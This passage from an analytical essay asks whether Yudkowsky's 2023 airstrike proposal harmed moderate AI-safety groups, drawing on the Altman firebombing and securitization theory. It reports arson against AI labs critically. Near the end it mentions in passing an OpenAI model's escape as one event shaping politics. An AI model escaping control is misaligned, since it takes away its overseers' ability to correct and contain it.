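4. Had they been ridiculing GPT as unimpressive until the week before?

Aaronson thought Yudkowsky could answer all four questions. In Yudkowsky's view, AI is different because it could become to humans what humans are to orangutans. A six-month pause is too short but better than nothing, and it will be safe to continue when somebody can explain mathematically why an AI won't do anything bad. GPT-4 is frightening because it is impressive. Aaronson did not accept Yudkowsky's conclusion, because he still saw too many gaps in the story leading from a more powerful GPT to everyone's death. But he called the position "intellectually consistent", whereas he was "deeply confused" by the signers who mocked both GPT and predictions of an apocalypse.

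Aaronson compared the moderates with the radical, as people do in a contrast effect, but the comparison made some of the moderates look worse. This was not assimilation, which would have required him to confuse the two. Contrast helps moderates with people who judge a proposal by how much they would have to give up, but people who judge it by whether the conclusion follows from the premises may prefer the radical. Academics are more likely than most to judge proposals by their logic.

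The harm was probably limited. Aaronson could have asked his four questions even if Yudkowsky had stayed silent. He was also open to a pause, and wrote that a single major tragedy caused by AI might be enough to persuade him.

### Did the moderates keep their distance?

Gupta and others found that moderates do better if outsiders can tell them apart from the radicals. Yudkowsky made that easier by announcing in a national magazine that he had not signed the letter, but the letter's organizers did less to distinguish themselves from him.

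In September 2023, Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, asked Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, what he had wanted to achieve with the letter. Tegmark answered that many people were anxious about AI but afraid of being "branded Luddite scaremongers", and that he had wanted to make it safe for them to talk. When Albergotti asked whether all automation research should stop, he replied, "We didn't call for a pause on everything." This distinguished the letter from a call for a total halt, but he did not mention Yudkowsky or the essay in the published interview.

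Dan Hendrycks also came close to the subject without naming anyone. He wanted the extinction statement to correct what he called a "very common misconception", that only "a handful of doomers" were worried. He evidently knew that the fear of extinction had an image problem, but he tried to fix it by showing that hundreds of respected people shared the fear, not by criticizing the people who had given it that image.

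These interviews were obvious occasions for Tegmark and Hendrycks to disavow the essay. They may have criticized it elsewhere, but a disavowal only works if people hear it. PauseAI was far clearer when it later denied any affiliation with Sam Kirchner or Stop AI.

They may have had good reasons to keep quiet. Condemning the proposed airstrikes would have drawn more attention to the idea. It would also have been awkward for Tegmark, who agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger and told Albergotti that if anyone builds a superintelligence that humans cannot control, "we all go extinct". He would have had to explain why that danger justified a six-month pause but not military force.

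Many signers of the letter held much milder views. In the spring of 2023, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. In *Why They're Worried* (2023), they found that most of them did not expect an apocalypse and almost none had much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line" but signed anyway. Others wanted to wake up regulators or, like the neuroethicist Peter Reiner, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

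Outsiders knew little about these differences. Struckman and Kupiec complained that the public had put nearly all the signers into a generic "letter supporter" bucket and had heard the opinions of only a few, such as Musk and Tegmark. This supports the idea that people lump AI's critics together, but people grouped these signers because they had all signed the same letter, so Yudkowsky was not to blame. Their sample is also small, and signers with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves.

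The letter's organizers seem to have kept their standing that year. TIME included Tegmark in its 2023 list of influential people in AI, and TIME's *Max Tegmark* credits the letter with helping to bring AI safety to public attention. TIME put Yudkowsky on the same list and noted that he had given a TED talk and appeared on a podcast hosted by Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman. TIME was not a neutral judge, since it had published his essay. Still, if even Yudkowsky was getting such invitations, it is hard to believe that a distant association with him lost the moderates many opportunities.

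### The Center for AI Safety and John Sherman

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), the organization behind the extinction statement, later had a more direct problem with a radical, and this time it acted quickly. John Sherman, a video producer from Baltimore, knew nothing about AI until he came across Yudkowsky's essay, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He began hosting a podcast about the danger, and CAIS hired him as its director of public engagement and national spokesperson. Hendrycks said the center was "thrilled" to have him. Sherman was to use new podcasts, video advertisements and influencers to reach people far outside universities and politics.

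A little over two weeks later, Sherman no longer worked at the center. Clips had surfaced of a podcast on which he said people should respond to the AI race by marching to the companies' laboratories to "burn them down". The center said the connotation of such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman regretted his words and said he had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

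No other episode connects the essay so directly to harm to the moderates. Sherman joined the movement because of the essay, the center hired him because he could talk to ordinary people, and his way of talking then became a liability. But he did not get the idea of burning down laboratories from Yudkowsky, who had asked governments to act. The known harm was also modest. The center lost a spokesperson and whatever he would have achieved, and it had to explain itself in public. Nobody has reported that a donor or a signer of the extinction statement left because of him.

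Some people in the movement worried more about what listeners might do than about its reputation. In *dirk's quick takes* (2025), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter argued that somebody with an extremist mindset could easily hear a call to burn down AI laboratories as a call to attack their staff, even though it is not literally one. On 22 November the commenter added that events of the past few days had made the warning "more prescient than I could have realized", apparently referring to Kirchner's disappearance and the lockdown at OpenAI.

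### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco and set fire to a gate. Nobody was hurt. Less than an hour later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, outside OpenAI's headquarters. According to court documents described in *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026), he had struck the glass doors with a chair and told security staff he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. He was carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction". Federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives.

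Reporters soon found his messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) gives the group's account:

- He had joined about two years earlier and posted 34 messages in all.
- None explicitly called for violence, but moderators considered one ambiguous and gave him a warning.
- He had no role in the group and never took part in its campaigns or events.
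- PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when the group realized that investigators might need them.

Fortune quotes a message he wrote in December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had also joined Stop AI's forum, where he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The moderators told him it would, and he stopped posting.

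PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally". The Future of Life Institute also condemned it, and its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the conversation about AI. Such public dissociation had been missing in 2023, but it is easier to condemn arson than an essay by someone who shares your fears. Fortune reports that the institute, which published the pause letter, is now PauseAI's largest single funder, so a critic who groups the two together has a better argument today than Andreessen had.

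### The critics of "doomer" writing

Several prominent people blamed the attack on writing about AI risk as well as on the suspect. Wright (2026) collected their remarks in *Why Altman (and AI) is under attack*. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that "the Doomers" hold a dark view of humanity and that such ideas "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against alarm about AI, read the suspect's posts and concluded that talk of existential risk had gradually radicalized him. She told Fortune that apocalyptic language can radicalize young, anxious people "even without explicit calls for violence".

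Wes Martin extended the charge to a moderate, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails*, Martin wrote that Moreno-Gama became a "crusader" after reading critics such as Yudkowsky, but that his manifesto also quotes Amodei's phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and his estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go very badly. Martin did not hold Amodei responsible, but he concluded that even mainstream talk about AI safety can feed extremism once somebody strips it of nuance.

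Martin's article supports the first premise, since he connects a firebombing with a signer of the extinction statement. But it also points to a weakness in the argument about taint. If reading about extinction drives people to violence, the extinction statement would be part of the cause even if Yudkowsky had never written for TIME. Altman signed the statement too, so Lehane was criticizing a fear that his employer had helped make respectable.

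Defenders replied first that the suspect did not belong to PauseAI. Holly Elmore, who said the connection had "smeared" her group, pointed out that he had posted on an open international server, separate from the channels PauseAI US uses to organize. This answers people who called him a PauseAI activist, but not Weiss-Blatt, who never claimed the group had sent him.

The other reply was that Yudkowsky's essay proposed action by states, not private citizens. This is a good answer to anyone who says he advocated the crime, but a weaker one to Krishnan, because a reader can accept Yudkowsky's description of the danger and reject his advice about what to do. Solana had warned of this possibility in 2023. He did not expect Yudkowsky himself to take up arms, but said there was no shortage of unstable people looking for a reason to do something crazy.

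Wright agreed that it is fair to ask whether some kinds of speech make violence more likely, but he thought the critics had picked the evidence that suited them. The suspect may have been angry because rich people were keeping arguments like Yudkowsky's from getting a fair hearing. Wright's example was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who had donated $50 million to a political group that fights AI regulation. We don't know enough about the suspect to say whether such speech or such anger mattered more. Mauro Lubrano, who studies violence against technology at the University of Bath, told Fortune that it is easy to confuse groups that want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology by force.

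Altman did not reject the moderates' concerns, even after the attack. A few hours later, he wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked everybody to tone down their rhetoric and tactics.

### Was there a measurable loss of support?

The attack did cause trouble for the activists, mainly for the groups that had been, or had grown out of, the radical flank of 2023. Elmore had flown to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress, and when she landed, people were asking her about a firebomb. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that some members were anxious about being too closely associated with the attack.

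No published poll compares trust in the Future of Life Institute or the Center for AI Safety shortly before and after 10 April, so a small loss of trust could have gone unnoticed. A large loss is hard to reconcile with polls from that September, in which majorities of Americans said that AI was developing too fast and might threaten human survival, or with PauseAI's November rally, which was about twice the size of the march it had joined in February.

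Transformer, however, found Reddit and Instagram users joking approvingly about the attack, some under their real names, and one asked where to contribute to bail. People who write such comments are not a representative sample, and no moderate would want their support. But the comments suggest that the attack did not make everyone think worse of the suspect's cause, and that Americans' anger at AI companies may have little to do with extinction.

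The moderates could still have lost credibility with people whom pollsters rarely reach. Krishnan advised the White House, and an official who agrees with him can decline a meeting without telling anyone why. In 2023, Andreessen was also writing more for investors and politicians than for the general public. To show such a loss, a historian would need diaries, emails or interviews in which an official says they ignored the pause letter or the extinction statement because of Yudkowsky's talk of airstrikes, rather than Musk's involvement, competition with China or disbelief.

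## Naming a threat and demanding emergency measures

An official could find Yudkowsky's airstrike proposal absurd and still worry about the danger he described. Asking people whether they support a moderate group can miss this, because one answer covers both the danger and the remedy. A theory from international security studies treats the two separately. It is about how a warning about survival can persuade people to accept measures they would normally refuse.

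### Threats, measures and audiences

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this theory of securitization in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). They asked how people come to treat something as a matter of survival, not whether the threat is real. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the difference by comparing traffic accidents with terrorism. Accidents kill far more people each year, yet most societies tolerate them, while governments since 2001 have suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism.

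Securitization begins with a securitizing move, in which somebody declares that a threat endangers the survival of something valuable and claims the right to stop the threat with emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. Buzan and his co-authors called the valuable thing the referent object. It is often a state, but it can also be an economy, a religious community or all of humanity. The move succeeds only if an audience accepts it. Otherwise the issue stays in ordinary politics, where people argue and compromise over it.

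Audiences are more likely to believe a speaker with authority, such as a minister or a general. Yudkowsky and Meindertsma held no office. The extinction statement's eminent signers gave it a clear advantage here.

Buzan and his co-authors distrusted securitization because a government can abuse the powers it gains, and they usually preferred to return issues to ordinary politics. Some critics answer that a few dangers, such as climate change, are serious enough to justify securitization. Yudkowsky argued much the same about AI.

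### What counts as acceptance?

The 1998 book is vague about how to tell whether an audience has accepted a threat. Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka (2016), in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, quote its requirement that the threat "gain enough resonance" to make emergency measures legitimate, and complain that nobody knows how to measure resonance. One researcher proposed looking for a change in policy, but that leaves open how large the change must be.

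A demand for emergency measures usually has more than one audience, and the public, political elites, technical officials and scientists each expect a different kind of argument. Balzacq and colleagues therefore advise researchers to find the "enabling audience", whose agreement allows somebody to act. For a halt to AI training in 2023, that audience was a few governments, above all the American one, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are American companies. Public polls and hostile headlines mattered mainly if they influenced those governments.

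Roe (2008), in *Actor, audience(s) and emergency measures*, studied Britain's decision to join the invasion of Iraq. Tony Blair lacked the public's moral support, but he won a vote in Parliament, which mattered more. Roe concluded that securitization has two stages: identification, in which an audience agrees that something is a threat, and mobilization, in which it agrees to extraordinary measures against it. An audience can complete the first stage without reaching the second.

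Buzan and his co-authors never quite settled whether securitization succeeds only if someone adopts emergency measures. Floyd (2016), in *Extraordinary or Ordinary Emergency Measures*, found that they define securitization in one passage by emergency action that breaks the rules, but say in another that nobody has to adopt an emergency measure. She added that democracies often answer security threats with ordinary laws. By her definition, securitization succeeds when a speaker identifies a threat that justifies a response, the speaker or someone acting on the speaker's instructions then acts differently, and the speaker justifies that action by citing the threat. She requires neither an audience's approval nor a threat to survival.

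### The four appeals as securitizing moves

| | Threat | Measure | Departure from normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction statement | Human extinction | None specified | None requested |
| Pause letter | A mixed list, including loss of control of civilization | A halt of at least six months, then regulation | A temporary moratorium if companies refuse |
| PauseAI | Human extinction | An indefinite pause under a treaty | An international agency with power over private research |
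| Yudkowsky's essay | Human extinction, as the expected outcome | An indefinite worldwide halt | Airstrikes on countries outside the agreement, despite a risk of nuclear war |

Yudkowsky's essay comes closest to the theory's model of a securitizing move. A textbook chapter from E-International Relations describes speakers who stress the urgency of a threat, warn of a point after which nothing else will matter, and offer a way out, often a military one. Yudkowsky did all three. Buzan and his colleagues wrote of a speaker "claiming a right to use whatever means are necessary", and Futurism paraphrased Yudkowsky as wanting to shut AI down "by any means necessary". But of the measures he proposed, only the airstrikes would have broken with normal politics, since laws and treaties are part of it.

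PauseAI made a drastic demand but proposed a conventional way to carry it out. In a later version of its proposal, PauseAI wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty creating an agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would have to approve new training runs above a size threshold, which PauseAI suggests setting at one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion in 2019, so the rule would cover systems far weaker than GPT-4. But governments regularly negotiate treaties, and nuclear inspectors visit reactors without a declared emergency.

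The pause letter was partly an attempt to bring AI into politics. The Future of Life Institute wrote that decisions about such powerful machines "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Until then, companies had mostly made those decisions in private. The institute's precedents for a pause were human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Countries have restricted cloning and such experiments mainly through laws, funding rules and professional norms, not emergency powers.

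The extinction statement is the hardest to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, examined 25 American texts about AI from government bodies, technical experts and the press. They distinguished threat-based securitization, which points to a direct danger to survival and justifies exceptional measures, from risk-based securitization, which points to conditions that might lead to harm and justifies precautions. They put the extinction statement in the threat-based group because it names extinction, treats the problem as urgent and compares AI with nuclear war.

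That is debatable. The statement's phrase "mitigating the risk" is closer to the language of precaution. Governments also deal with pandemics and nuclear weapons largely through routine work such as vaccine research and arms inspections. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Dan Hendrycks asked for the same level of effort that the world had put into avoiding nuclear war, along with guardrails and new institutions, which are ordinary policy.

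### Accepting the threat and refusing the measure

Suppose an official read the extinction statement in June 2023 and remembered the essay. The official might have reasoned that if people who expect AI to kill everyone end up proposing to bomb data centers, something must be wrong with their expectation. In that case, the essay harmed the statement, which was vulnerable because it proposed no measure of its own as an alternative to airstrikes.

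The official could also have taken the danger seriously but dismissed the airstrikes and looked for something more practical. In that case, it helped that the statement named no measures, because the official could respond with almost any policy, including one the government had already planned. The essay might have made that policy look restrained, or it might have made no difference.

If most officials reasoned backward, we would expect governments to have avoided talk of extinction after March 2023 or mentioned it only to dismiss it. If most judged the threat separately, we would expect governments to have repeated the warning while ignoring demands for a halt.

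### What governments said in 2023

Governments were talking about the risk of extinction from AI even before the extinction statement. On the day it was published, Lazar and colleagues observed that 10 Downing Street had already invoked this risk and that a White House strategy document had mentioned it. Downing Street did so after Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May, listing "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Sunak shared the extinction statement online when it came out and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this".

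Political leaders continued to cite the warning in official speeches. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement aloud in her annual address to the European Parliament. Sunak quoted it in a speech a few days before the Bletchley summit. He said that in the most extreme case humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that experts disagreed about this and nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet.

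At the summit on 1 November, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anybody intended it. They did not use the word "extinction", so their warning was weaker than the one von der Leyen and Sunak had quoted.

Two prominent leaders quoted the extinction statement word for word five to seven months after Yudkowsky's essay, which is evidence against the idea that he had made the subject off-limits to politicians. Other officials may have avoided it because of him, and there is no way to tell from speeches what someone chose to leave out. But in Europe, at least, a politician could repeat the warning without having to defend his remarks about airstrikes.

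### What governments did in 2023

The same leaders showed no interest in a halt. In the speech in which she quoted the extinction statement, von der Leyen also offered to open Europe's supercomputers to start-ups that wanted to train AI models. Sunak said Britain would not rush to regulate. These are the main demands of 2023 and what became of them by the end of the year:

| Demand | Made by | Response |
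|---|---|---|
| Treat extinction risk as a priority | Center for AI Safety | Leaders quoted the statement, and Britain hosted a summit |
| Pause the largest training runs for six months | Future of Life Institute | No government ordered a pause |
| Track large concentrations of computing power | Future of Life Institute and Yudkowsky | President Biden ordered companies to report large clusters and training runs |
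| Let outside experts audit AI systems | Future of Life Institute | Some companies agreed to voluntary government tests |
| Sign a treaty to pause AI | PauseAI | Countries signed a declaration without binding limits and planned more summits |
| Close large clusters and enforce a worldwide ban by airstrikes if necessary | Yudkowsky | No government adopted any of it |

PauseAI got the summit it had protested for, but not the treaty. In *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)*, the group says Britain announced the event "just 5 weeks" after PauseAI's first protest. By the group's own list of protests, the interval was only 19 days, which makes it even less likely that the protests prompted the announcement.

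Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 was the most forceful American response. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any model known at the time had used, and had to share the results of their safety tests. They also had to report where their large computing clusters were. Yudkowsky had also wanted to locate these clusters, so that they could be shut down.

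Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that such reporting rules are standard in the aviation and pharmaceutical industries, where nobody considers them emergency measures. The legal basis was less ordinary, since Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Floyd considers it exceptional for a state to use existing emergency legislation on a new kind of problem, so the order's legal basis could count as exceptional even if its content was routine.

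### Partial success or absorption?

People who think the securitizing move partly succeeded can point to Roe's two stages, identifying a threat and mobilizing against it. Several governments identified AI as a possible source of catastrophe, which few had done a year earlier, but no government mobilized for a halt. Britain and the United States set up institutes to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.

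Sunak's case fully meets Floyd's definition of success, because he named a threat, created an institute and justified the institute by that threat. But this makes Sunak the successful securitizing actor. The Center for AI Safety could not instruct a government, so at most it gave him a sentence to quote.

The other reading is that governments absorbed the alarm into normal regulation. Olaf Corry describes a related process, "riskification", in which officials manage a risk permanently with monitoring and safety margins instead of fighting a threat with exceptional measures. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found this pattern in Biden's order. Of the passages they labeled in it, 42 percent concerned risk and 20 percent regulation, while fewer than 2 percent concerned militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, militarization made up almost 11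 percent and regulation about 3 percent.

Counts like these describe only how officials wrote, and a frightened government might still write like a regulator, so the history of the measures is better evidence. The European Commission had proposed its AI Act in 2021, and the White House had published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights five months before the pause letter. Much of what governments did in 2023 continued work that began before anyone demanded a pause. The summit and the testing institutes, however, concentrated on the most advanced models and are hard to imagine without that year's alarm.

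Both readings are partly right. The warning changed what governments paid attention to, but they responded with tools they already had and did not limit how powerful a model anyone could train. The American response was also easy to reverse, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Haines would have recognized the pattern, since officials again passed over the radicals' demands and granted some of the moderates' milder ones. But this is weaker evidence that the radicals helped than it first appears. Governments also ignored the letter's central demand, a six-month pause, so any contrast with Yudkowsky did not make that acceptable to them. The measures they did adopt were easy to grant, and the AI companies did not resist much of what was adopted. Altman had asked the Senate for regulation in May. Because reporting rules could satisfy both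 worried scientists and the industry, governments did not need the threat of something worse to persuade them.

A government can also accept that AI is a matter of survival and conclude that it must build the most powerful system first, which was not the aim of any of the four appeals. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended speeding up AGI development with a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that this kind of rivalry could even tempt one country to attack another's data centers to prevent it from gaining an insurmountable lead, whereas Yudkowsky had proposed airstrikes to stop anyone from building such a powerful system.

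They also cite research by Nathan Sears, who found that earlier attempts to unite countries against threats to all of humanity failed mainly because great powers put their own security first. If he is right, the biggest obstacle to the pause letter was competition between the United States and China, which Yudkowsky could not have removed by being more tactful.

### A ban in Congress and a British call for control

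Elected politicians now propose measures that in 2023 came mostly from activists. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in early December.

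A senator who declares an emergency and demands a ban is making a securitizing move with far more authority than Yudkowsky had. But Congress, the enabling audience, has not accepted the move, since it has not passed the bill. Sanders and Casar are also seeking this extraordinary measure through ordinary legislation, which other members can debate, amend or reject.

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, asked for less on 30 November 2026, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham indicated that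 such principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). His warning is more urgent than the Bletchley Declaration's, but his proposal is closer to that declaration than to a ban.

The bill and the speech show how much politicians can now say in public. In March 2023 White House reporters laughed at the prediction that everyone would die, and three and a half years later a senator could base legislation on a similar fear. The Overton window has moved, but we can't tell from this who moved it. By 2026 any politician could have reacted to the OpenAI model's escape, the company leaders' calls for a slowdown, or the polls without having heard of Yudkowsky or PauseAI.

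Even if Sanders had taken the idea of a ban directly from Yudkowsky, that would not be a radical flank effect, because Yudkowsky would only have persuaded him to make a radical demand. Burnham's call is a better candidate, because he made a moderate demand while others were asking for a ban. But in November 2026 the obvious radical proposal to compare it with was the bill in Congress, not Yudkowsky's 2023 magazine essay.

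Opponents still put everyone who warns about AI in one camp. Palladium's *Frontier Panic* places Yudkowsky "at the center of AI apocalypticism" and describes Sanders, the Vatican and critics of AI from across the political spectrum as part of a growing swarm. Andreessen similarly grouped the pause letter with airstrikes in 2023, but the people critics now group with Yudkowsky include a senator and a pope. The association might lower a reader's opinion of them or raise a reader's opinion of him. Crediting the radicals of 2023 with the bill or the British proposal would require more direct evidence, such as an early draft, or a member of Sanders's or Burnham's staff who remembers that the essay or the protests made the milder options easier to defend.
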